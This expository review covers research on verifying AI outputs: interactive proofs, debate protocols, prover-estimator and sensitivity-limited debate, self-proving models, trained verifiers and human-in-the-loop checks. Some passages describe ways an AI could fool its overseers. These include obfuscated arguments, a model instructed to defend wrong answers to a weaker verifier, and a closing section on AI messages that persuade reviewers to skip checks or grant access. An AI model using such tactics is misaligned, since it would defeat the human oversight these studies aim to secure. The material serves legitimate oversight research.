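A proof system relativises if it still works when the prover and the verifier can both query the same oracle, whatever its answers are. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that the most famous theorem about interactive proofs does not relativise. This is Shamir's 1992 theorem that a single prover can convince an efficient verifier of the answer to any problem solvable with polynomial memory. They also cite the view of UK AISI's alignment team that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

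### When the outcome hangs on every answer

No redesign can solve this for all computations. Chen and colleagues report that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that some computations have no interactive proof that relativises. The difficulty arises when a computation depends on the answers to many questions and changing any one answer would change the outcome. The verifier then saves nothing, because it has to check every answer.

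Suppose the contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if the lawyer accepts each one. If the lawyer accepts them all, an honest AI must be able to convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3. Now suppose the lawyer would reject one randomly chosen clause. A dishonest AI can send exactly what an honest one would have sent for a flawless contract, and the verifier can detect this only by asking the lawyer about that clause.

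If the verifier asks about k clauses, it finds the bad one with probability at most k/1,000, so it accepts the contract with probability at least 2/3 − k/1,000. Soundness requires the acceptance probability to be at most 1/3, so k must be at least 334. Longer messages from the AI don't help, because a dishonest AI can fake them too.

### One AI and a small share of wrong answers

Chen and colleagues therefore study robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its outcome stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers change. After a change, the computation continues from the new answer, which may lead to different questions for the oracle later on. Only the direct changes count towards ε.

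For example, 10,000 people comment on a plan for a new road, and an AI reports that at least 60% of the comments support it. A person has to judge what each comment says. If fewer than 59% really support the plan, more than 1% of the AI's answers must be wrong. The simplest protocol for such claims has three steps:

1. The AI lists all the questions and answers and commits to the list with a hash tree.
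2. The AI uses Kilian's protocol to show that the program, given these answers, asks exactly these questions and reaches the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random entries. The AI opens them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and compares the answers.

Because of step 2, the AI can cheat only by putting false answers in the list. If at most a share ε of them are false, they don't change the outcome, so the claim is still true. If more are false, the chance that the verifier picks only correct entries is at most e⁻², or about 14%. With ε at 1%, the verifier has to ask a person to judge 200 of the 10,000 comments. With 1,375 comments, the chance of error falls below one in a million, and the same number would be enough for a list of a million comments.

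If there are a million comments of 1,000 characters each, the AI has to send the 1,375 comments and their hashes, which take about 2.3 megabytes. Kilian's protocol adds about a hundred kilobytes. The full set of comments would take a gigabyte.

### Checksums that fix the answers level by level

This protocol is an argument, so a prover that can find hash collisions can defeat it. To get soundness against every prover, Chen and colleagues replace the cryptography with a proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of the input. The input is the true list of questions and answers, and the property is that the program accepts when run on it. If the AI's claim is false, robustness ensures that the true list is far from every list the program would accept.

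The verifier doesn't have the list, however, and must ask the AI for each entry it reads. The verifier can check an answer by asking the oracle, but it must also check that the program would have asked that question. With the road comments this is easy, because the questions don't depend on any answers and the AI can prove them correct with an ordinary interactive proof.

Follow-up questions are harder to verify. Suppose the program first asks which comments mention flooding, and then asks whether each of those raises a serious objection. The AI must show that its second-level questions follow from the first-level answers. It could use another proof of proximity, but this would show only that the questions follow from some list close to the true first-level answers. There are many such lists, and the AI could choose among them after learning which entries the verifier requests. That would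 make the proof worthless, because a proof of proximity works only if the prover can't change the input during the conversation.

To prevent this, the AI first sends a checksum for each level, which it calculates from that level's list of questions and answers with an error-correcting code. Any two different lists close to the true one have different checksums, so at most one such list fits the checksum, and the AI can't switch to another.

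The verifier then works backwards from the outcome. It asks the AI for a proof of proximity showing that the program accepts, and samples entries from all levels. For the sampled questions in the last level, it asks for a proof that they follow from the earlier levels, which leads it to sample more entries from those levels. It repeats this until only questions from the first level remain, which it checks with an ordinary interactive proof. In every proof of proximity, the AI must also show that its lists match the checksums.

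Unlike a hash, a checksum binds even a prover with unlimited computing power, but it is much longer. At the length Chen and colleagues give, a checksum for 10,000 questions with an ε of 1% is about half as long as the complete list. Each level needs its own checksum, so two levels take about as much communication as sending the list. The protocol saves the experts' time, but it saves communication only if ε is much smaller.

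### One question to an oracle with algebraic structure

The computation doesn't have to be robust if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree that the verifier can query at any point. The AI commits to a polynomial G that encodes its questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers, and uses Kilian's protocol to show that these questions and answers lead to the claimed result. If the AI is honest, F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u) at every point u. If any answer is wrong, F(u) and the oracle's answer to G(u) are different polynomials in u, so they disagree at almost every point. The verifier picks a random u, has the AI open G(u) and F(u), and queries the oracle once to check that its answer to G(u) is F(u).

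Chen and colleagues suggest using this for databases such as the web, because a standard method turns any database into such a polynomial. But someone the verifier trusts must compute the polynomial's value at a random point, and that value depends on every entry in the database. A lawyer can't take the oracle's place, since asking for G(u) is almost never a meaningful question.

Their four theorems compare as follows. D is the depth of the computation (the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before), d is the number of levels of questions, and "about" means the figure ignores logarithmic factors.

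| Setting | Sound against | Chance of error | Queries to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no follow-up questions | all provers | 2^(−σ) | O(σ/ε) | about D |
| Robust, with follow-up questions | all provers | 2^(−σ) | about σd/ε | about dD |
| Robust, with hash tree | provers with limited computing power | 1/2 | O(1/ε) | O(1) |
| Low-degree oracle | provers with limited computing power | negligible | 1 | O(log n) |

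### How robust human judgement is

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for computations that rely on people. Because people make mistakes, a verdict is unreliable if a few different answers would overturn it. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This kind of redundancy doesn't help with the contract. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses and the majority decides. Changing three of the 5,000 answers can still change the verdict on the contract, so the computation tolerates only two changed answers, and ε is 0.04%. The verifier then has to check 2/ε = 5,000 answers, which is all of them. The judgement on each clause is more reliable, but the verdict on the contract still depends on every clause. Asking five lawyers also doesn't help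 if they all share a mistaken belief.

Even a majority vote doesn't strictly meet the definition of robustness, which covers every input, including votes that are almost tied. But the proofs use robustness only to ensure that a false claim requires many false answers, and a margin is enough for that, as with the 60% and 59% in the road example.

A more practical problem is that the verifier rejects at the first mismatch, so an honest AI has to know how the verifier's expert will answer every question. An honest AI that disagrees with the expert on 0.5% of questions passes 200 checks only 37% of the time and 1,375 checks 0.1% of the time. The verifier could tolerate some mismatches, as an auditor does when graders disagree, but would then need more checks.

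Someone also has to write the program that turns human answers into a verdict, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle such tasks and which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

### Two AIs that argue against each other

With a second AI, the judge can check the contract by asking the lawyer a single question. Alice and Bob are the two AIs here, as in work on debate, and neither is trusted. Alice claims that all 1,000 clauses are acceptable. Bob wins if he can refute her, so he names a clause he expects the lawyer to reject, and the judge asks the lawyer about only that clause.

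Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two provers defend opposite claims, and a weaker judge decides who wins. The rules are meant to make honesty the winning strategy. Refereed learning also uses two provers, but it assumes that one of them is honest.

Debate can also handle very long computations. Suppose Alice claims that a program outputs "yes" after 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) steps. She states what the program's memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. Alice then states the memory's contents halfway through that half, and so on. After 40 rounds, the judge has only one step left to check. If that step is a question to the lawyer, the judge asks the lawyer.

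Debate doesn't require turning the lawyer's answers into a polynomial, so it relativises. Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle every problem that Shamir's theorem covers, with or without an oracle.

### What the judge reads and what the debaters send

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits the judge can read, from the input and the transcript together, and still reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays perfectly.

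Suppose the question is whether a circuit outputs 0 or 1 on a given input. The circuit has s gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice claims that the output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate where he says she made a mistake. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log s bits, and Alice's values for the gate's output and two inputs. (If an input to the gate is part of the circuit's input, the judge reads it from the circuit's input instead.) Bob wins if the gate would not produce that output from those inputs, or if he names the final gate and Alice's value for it is 1.

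If the output is 0, Alice can write down the true values, and Bob has no mistake to name. If the output is 1, she must write 1 for the final gate or make a mistake somewhere before it. The judge therefore needs at most log s + 3 bits, which is about 33 for a billion gates.

However, Alice has to write a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, and someone has to store them where the judge can look up individual positions. Bob needs access to all of them to find a mistake. The judge reads only 33 bits, but the amount the debaters send is about as large as the circuit. If Alice commits to her values with a hash tree and opens only three of them, the judge receives about 23,000 bits, but Bob still needs the complete list, and the verdict depends on the hash function.

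The debaters can send much less if the circuit is shallow. Suppose it has 40 levels that alternate between AND and OR gates, with an AND gate at the end. Alice again claims that the output is 0. An AND gate outputs 0 only if one of its inputs is 0, so she uses one bit to say which. That input comes from an OR gate. If Alice is wrong, one of the OR gate's inputs is 1, and Bob uses one bit to say which. They take turns until they reach a bit of the circuit's input. Alice wins if that bit is 0, and otherwise Bob wins.

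The transcript is 40 bits long, however many gates the circuit has. The judge reads all of it and one bit of the input. For a billion gates, the judge reads 41 bits instead of 33, but the debaters send 40 bits instead of about a billion.

Alice and Bob can also apply the first method to the judge's own work. Alice writes down every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob names a wrong step. Any debate with a judge of polynomial size thus has a version in which the judge reads only O(log n) bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the questions with such debates are exactly those that a computer can answer with polynomial amounts of memory and advice, where the advice depends only on the length of the input.

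The paper's figure of around 20 queries by the judge for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem, is the theoretical minimum, and the method can require more. For example, if the original judge's calculation takes 10¹⁸ gates, the new judge reads about 63 bits.

### Why a slightly higher minimum would be a breakthrough

The minimum of 20 comes from counting the positions a judge could read. A judge who reads b bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2ᵇ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on each of the n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so b must be at least log n. A judge who tosses coins and may err a third of the time still has to read at least log n − 3 bits.

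Suppose someone proved that judges must read at least log n + 6 bits to settle the value of some polynomial-time function on n-bit inputs. A function with a circuit of s gates never requires more than log s + 3 bits, so log s would have to be at least log n + 3, and every circuit for the function would need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved for a function of this kind is about 5n. For a million-bit input, proving that judges need 26 bits instead of 20 would therefore be a new result about circuits, a field in which progress is notoriously difficult.

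The judge in these theorems is a fixed procedure that reads bits, so the theorems don't cover human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits a judge needs to read when some steps involve asking people questions.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The theorems also assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. According to Chen and colleagues, debate between two real AI systems requires that they have an incentive to argue against each other, that they be equally capable, and that one of them be truthful. If Bob is weaker than Alice, he may miss the bad clause, and the judge will accept the contract. Two copies of the same model are equally capable, but they may both miss the clause. Irving, Christiano and Amodei themselves noted that debate favours the truth only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

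Lying is sometimes easier than refuting a lie. In 2020, Barnes described "obfuscated arguments", which contain a flaw that nobody can find with a realistic amount of computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a number that is the product of two large random primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors efficiently.

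Suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. Whichever interval he picks, Alice divides it into ten again. In the end, the judge tests a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor, and Alice wins. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

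One remedy is to make Alice write out her full argument, so that Bob only has to check each step. Alice couldn't do this for x, which has far too many possible factors to list. In 2024, some of the same researchers used this idea to build a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power. But the debaters can then no longer focus on a small part of an argument that is too long to write down.

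### Estimates instead of accusations

In prover-estimator debate, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true, not find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She breaks this subclaim down too, and Bob estimates the parts. When his new estimates imply a different probability for the subclaim than he gave before, Alice gains if she named the right direction and loses otherwise. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

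With the ten intervals, Bob can say that exactly one contains the factor and that all ten are equally likely. His estimates imply that Alice's overall claim is certainly false, even though each of her subclaims is 90% likely to be true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick an interval that doesn't contain it, and Bob's 90% estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that interval into ten parts, Bob can say that each part is 99% likely not to contain the factor, which leaves her even less to gain.

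Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her from profiting, on average, from false claims. His size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so q must be small. Their proof repeatedly looks for a way Alice could tell Bob's estimates from the truth, then corrects the estimates. Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because it requires knowing the truth, so developers would have to hope that training finds a suitable Bob.

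Honest provers face a new problem, because Bob can make a true claim look false by casting a little doubt on each part of it. Suppose a claim is true only if all of its 100 subclaims are. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that he doesn't know which. By his account, each subclaim has only a 1% chance of being false, but the whole claim has no chance of being true.

Alice therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ·ε. The argument with 100 subclaims has a ρ of 100, which is too high to be useful. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol may reject the claim. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument doesn't make the protocol more likely to accept a false claim.

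These guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for each one, and the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice's. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a simpler protocol that doesn't use estimates. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If small errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion, Bob points this out and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with it, until they reach a question a person can answer.

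Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26% chance of picking one she lied about, even if he doesn't know which papers are flawed. If Alice had said 50, she could have lied about only one, and Bob's chance of picking it would have been 2%.

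Li and colleagues measure an argument's sensitivity by its fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and the sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of the weights. If Alice says that 66 papers support the claim, Bob can give each of them a weight of 1/17, and the sum is about 3.9. If she says 50, each needs a weight of 1, and the sum is 50. For an argument in which all q subclaims must be true, the sensitivity is q.

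The protocol limits the sensitivity to at most ρ, and Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's claim is false, correcting all her lies would change the conclusion, so the lies have a total weight of at least 1. All the weights together sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. The debate then continues with that false subclaim, and the same reasoning applies. Over d rounds, Bob catches Alice with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

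With a limit of 4 and three rounds, the chance of catching a false claim in one debate is 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss. Catching a false claim with 99% probability takes 293 debates, each ending with at most one question to a person. If every claim has 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would take nearly a million questions.

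Alice's argument about the factors of x would fail immediately because all ten of its subclaims must be true, which gives it a sensitivity of 10. An honest argument of the same form for a number that really is prime would fail for the same reason, so Alice would need a different kind of argument for such a number.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. Bob doesn't need to be as capable as Alice. He only analyses the structure of her argument and tosses coins, so a trusted program could do his job, and one AI would be enough. Li and colleagues note that the random checks in Chen, Kalai and Xi's protocol correspond to giving all answers equal weight. Their own protocol allows unequal weights, and Alice can break down her claims as the debate goes on, whereas Chen, Kalai and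 Xi's protocol needs a complete program at the start.

Li and colleagues also show that no other protocol can do much better if it can learn how people judge only by asking them questions. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 0.98·ρᵈ questions, whatever Alice tells it. For a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 63 questions. To get below this limit, a protocol would have to exploit structure in the oracle's answers, as the one for low-degree polynomials does. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could analyse human judgement like a program's code, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption might help.

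For a contract with 1,000 clauses that must all be acceptable, the minimum is 980 questions. The judge asked only one question in the debate about the contract, but the minimum also includes Bob's questions. Bob can name the bad clause only if he has asked the lawyer about most clauses or can predict the lawyer's answers. A second AI therefore saves the lawyer time only if it can predict the lawyer's judgement well.

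## Provers and verifiers that are trained networks

Neural networks learn from examples and may not follow the procedure they are meant to. If only the prover is a network, soundness still holds because it applies to every possible prover, but the network may fail to prove true claims. If the verifier is also a network, the usual proofs of soundness no longer apply.

### A trained prover and a hand-written verifier

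In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover. A self-proving model answers a question and then proves to a fixed verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is an ordinary program with a proof of soundness. A user can't learn much about a particular answer from the model's average accuracy, but can run the verifier on that answer.

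Training affects only how often the verifier accepts the model's answer and proof. If the verifier accepts them for 90% of questions, and accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 1%, then at least 89% of the model's answers are correct.

The experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159, it is 53. To prove this, the model sends 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that 53 divides both inputs and that 1·212 + (−1)·159 = 53. A wrong answer can't pass both checks. An answer above 53 doesn't divide both inputs, and an answer below 53 can't be a sum of multiples of 212 and 159, because every such sum is a multiple of 53. For inputs up to 10,000, neither number in the proof has to exceed 5,000 in absolute value, so the proof fits in 28 bits.

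Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters in several ways. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that the verifier accepted. The conversations can come from an honest prover or be built by choosing a solution first and then making a problem it solves. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. This stage requires no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time, so training starts with transcript learning. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of this method.

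Annotated transcript learning adds the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the two numbers in the proof. The model writes these steps before the proof but doesn't send them, so the verifier still receives at most 28 bits.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
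| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of inputs. A user who relies on the verifier has to discard these answers. Annotation reduced this share to 2.6%. The annotated models also proved answers for inputs that need more steps than the annotations showed. Reinforcement learning was much slower. It took over a month on one graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for an annotated run. (The paper is inconsistent about where this run started, giving success rates of 40% and 48% in different places.)

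The greatest common divisor is an easy test case because the verifier could quickly compute it without help. The proof is also a single message, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network can learn to answer a series of unpredictable questions. And the method requires a separate model for each task.

Shorter proofs may make training easier. Amit and colleagues prove that the number of examples transcript learning needs grows at most with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends. Halving the length of the proof therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. But the theorem assumes that the training problem is concave, which is generally not true for deep neural networks.

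### Training the verifier as well

Nobody can write a complete verifier for a task like checking whether a program meets a specification written in ordinary language. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore train the verifier on labelled examples to question the prover. They build on prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021 to train the prover and verifier together.

In their main protocol, the prover benefits whenever the verifier accepts, whether the claim is true or false. The verifier tries to minimise the sum of two error probabilities, one for the true claim it handles worst and one for the false claim it handles worst. A verifier that ignores both the claim and the prover always has a sum of 1. For example, the sum is 0 + 1 if it always accepts and ½ + ½ if it tosses a coin.

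If the sum is below 1 even against the most damaging prover, the verifier accepts every true claim with a higher probability than any false one. Repeating the conversation can widen this difference. Hammond and Adam-Day call such a system valid and prove that the valid systems are exactly the approximate Stackelberg equilibria of the game. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier fixes its strategy first, the prover chooses its best response, and the verifier couldn't have done better by fixing a different strategy.

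This correspondence between equilibria and valid proof systems fails in the one-message game of Anil and colleagues when the prover and verifier can use less restricted strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day give a problem where some equilibria are not valid proof systems and some valid proof systems are not equilibria.

The protocols they compare also differ in what they could check in theory:

| Protocol | Provers | Messages from each prover | Claims it could check |
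|---|---|---|---|
| One-message game | 1 | one | those with short proofs (NP) |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | 2, opposed | one | those with short proofs that a randomised verifier can check |
| Debate | 2, opposed | several | those decidable with polynomial memory |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | several | those decidable with polynomial memory |
| The same with two provers | 2, kept apart | several | those with exponentially long proofs |

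Keeping two provers apart helps because the verifier can cross-examine them, asking each about the same part of a program without either knowing what the other has said. Hammond and Adam-Day also describe zero-knowledge versions, in which training penalises the prover for revealing anything beyond the answer.

The theorem doesn't explain how to reach an equilibrium. It concerns the worst error over all possible inputs, while training usually reduces the average error on a dataset, and a low average can hide rare failures. The theorem also requires the prover to respond as well as it can to the verifier's final strategy. During training, the verifier faces a prover that is only partly trained, so it may look sound only because the prover is weak.

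### Matching graphs and checking programs

Hammond and Adam-Day first tested small networks on pairs of graphs with about ten points each. The verifier had to decide whether the two graphs had the same structure. The researchers could limit how well the verifier did alone by restricting the number of layers in its network.

The verifier learned to classify valid instances almost perfectly with the many-message, one-prover protocol, while the other protocols brought no improvement. A simple strategy for this problem is for the verifier to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The verifier can't ask in the one-message protocol, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. Verifiers that could not solve the task alone gained most from the prover's help.

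A hand-written verifier could confirm from a single 40-bit message that two such graphs match. The prover would list the matching point for each of the ten points, and the verifier would check every connection, so it would never accept a false match. A theoretical limit on what a protocol can check therefore doesn't predict what networks will learn to check with it.

The other experiment used Python programming problems with human-written solutions. Hammond and Adam-Day had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of two solutions to each problem, typically by changing about seven characters, and confirmed that the altered program failed at least one test. GPT-4o was the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Both went through eight rounds of expert iteration, in which models train on their own successful conversations.

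Every protocol was slightly more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The many-message protocols with one prover and with two cooperating provers did best, improving accuracy by about 11%. These are 2024 models, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be with current ones.

Part of the improvement may also come from a weakness in how the lone verifier was trained. It accepted few programs at first, and expert iteration kept only the conversations in which it judged correctly, so it learned to accept even fewer. Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the true answers during training. The lone verifier then became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little.

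### What a measured error rate leaves open

The verifier for greatest common divisors rejects every wrong answer from any prover, including ones not yet built. Hammond and Adam-Day measured the errors of their trained program verifier against the provers they had trained. A stronger prover, or one that keeps training after the verifier has stopped, may find mistakes in the verifier that these provers missed. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods don't yet guarantee safety.

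Testing also needs a lot of data to establish error rates as low as those that proofs provide. To show with 95% confidence that a verifier errs less than once in a million cases, researchers would have to run about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for the prover and the kind of programs they tested.

Repetition may not help either, unlike in an interactive proof, because a trained verifier may accept the same faulty program in every run. Hammond and Adam-Day tested for this by running each test case ten times and counting the cases the verifier got wrong every time. Most interactive protocols had far fewer such cases than the verifier alone, and the protocol with two cooperating provers had the fewest. Adding true answers during training reduced the number for every protocol.

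### A verifier that makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* keeps a guarantee against all provers but allows for a human verifier who makes mistakes. The person asks the model for details and runs a series of checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the passed checks provide enough evidence.

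Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check when the person makes no mistakes, and let c be the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check ends in a pass. A false claim then passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 20, which keeps the risk of accepting a false claim at or below 5%.

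If the claim is false, the evidence in each round grows by a factor of 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it doesn't grow. A quantity that starts at 1, is never negative and doesn't grow on average has a probability of at most 1/20 of ever reaching 20. The rounds don't have to be independent, so the model may adapt its answers to the conversation, as long as the probability that the evidence grows is at most q̄ in every round, whatever happened before.

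Suppose a person reviews a matrix product using a version of Freivalds' check that misses an error at most half the time, and carries out each check correctly about 99% of the time. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by about 1.98. The evidence reaches about 15 after four passes and about 31 after five, which is enough for the person to accept. For a correct product to pass, the model must also answer adequately in every round. If it has a 99% chance of doing so each time, a correct product passes all five checks with probability at least 91%.

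The paper compares this with having the person multiply the matrices directly, using the same total effort. It assumes that the person gets this longer task right 93.8% of the time, so the risk of accepting a wrong product could be as high as 6.2%, above the 5% limit. Five easy checks can give a better guarantee than one exact but difficult check. But this result depends on the assumed difficulty of each task. If direct multiplication is half as hard as the paper assumes, the risk of accepting a wrong product that way falls to 3.4%.

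More checks don't always help, because each gives a true claim another chance to fail. In one example, q is 20%, and the person's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per check as they tire. Reviews of two to 11 checks keep the risk of accepting a false claim to at most 10% and the risk of rejecting a true one to at most 20%. Reviews of more than 11 checks don't guarantee the second limit.

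Some reviews can't meet both targets, however many checks they include. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule satisfies 100 requirements, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements with 90% reliability. If one requirement is violated, each check has a 1% chance of selecting it, so the organiser needs 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of missing the violation to 5%. A correct schedule's guaranteed chance of passing that many checks is 0.9³³², which is less than one in a trillion.

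Whether the theorem applies to real people depends mainly on c. The value of c must hold after every possible conversation, including one where the model gives accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely. A study that finds people 99% reliable on average doesn't establish this. The soundness proof covers all provers, but only if somebody can justify the values of q and c. The paper includes no tests of human reviewers.

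### Simulations with two language models

The paper does report conversations in which one language model questions another. The results show how well newer models judge each other's answers, but they don't test the theorems, because the models had no special training for this and the verifier followed neither the prescribed checks nor the evidence rule. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection across many subjects. The table gives the share of the prover's initial answers that the verifier accepted unchanged.

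| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
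| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

The researchers also told Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, but the comparison is uneven because honest mistakes tend to occur on the hardest questions, while the deliberate lies covered all the questions. A prover trained to deceive this verifier might also succeed more often than one only instructed to do so.

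On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was correct. The paper suggests that Haiku may lack the knowledge to check hard claims and may question only the parts it understands. In the model for human reviewers, q would then be too high or c too low for a review of any length to meet both targets.

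## Messages that may influence the checker before they are verified

When Haiku questioned Sonnet, it had to read Sonnet's arguments before it could judge them. In the formal models, a message has no effect unless the verifier accepts it, but reading a message can change how a person or a language model behaves. An argument from an AI might lead a reviewer to skip the remaining checks, trust the AI on some other matter or give it access to a system. Even a program may have a bug that lets a specially built message take control of it. Soundness limits only how often a verifier accepts a false claim, so the AI can do these kinds of harm even if the verdict is "reject".

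Operators can replace the assumption of the formal models with one of four weaker ones:

| What is safe to read | What the operators can then do |
|---|---|
| Any message: reading may change the checker, but not harmfully | Let a person read the AI's full argument |
| Only short messages | Let a person read a few words, or an answer from a short list |
| Only messages that a fixed program reads | Have a program check the proof, report "accept" or "reject", and delete the proof |
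| Only messages that leave the AI nothing to choose | Have a program confirm that no other message would answer the question, then pass it on |

### How far a text can move its reader

It is hard to argue that any message is safe. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for political positions in text conversations. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI systems moved their readers' opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points, and by about 10 after practising against the AI that had beaten them. In a separate experiment, AI also raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

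Shorter messages reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words per message and a human writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, but it still moved opinions by nearly 10 points. It sent about six of these messages per conversation, or 350 words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word takes about 13 bits, so 350 words take about 4,700 bits. A channel of a few thousand bits can therefore carry a persuasive conversation.

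The limit also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Readers' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Hiding the reader's identity from the AI may not help much either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring messages to the reader, although it cites a study that found tailored messages significantly more persuasive.

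The people in these experiments gave opinions on policy, and reviewers who follow a fixed list of checks may be harder to influence. The effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But a reviewer usually gives a verdict soon after reading, when the effect is strongest.

### Counting the messages that could do harm

A short message is safer because the AI has fewer messages to choose from. Suppose a uniformly random b-bit message causes some bad event, such as a reviewer skipping a check, with probability p. Then a message the AI chooses causes the event with probability at most 2ᵇ·p. If b is 10 and p is one in a million, this bound is about one in a thousand.

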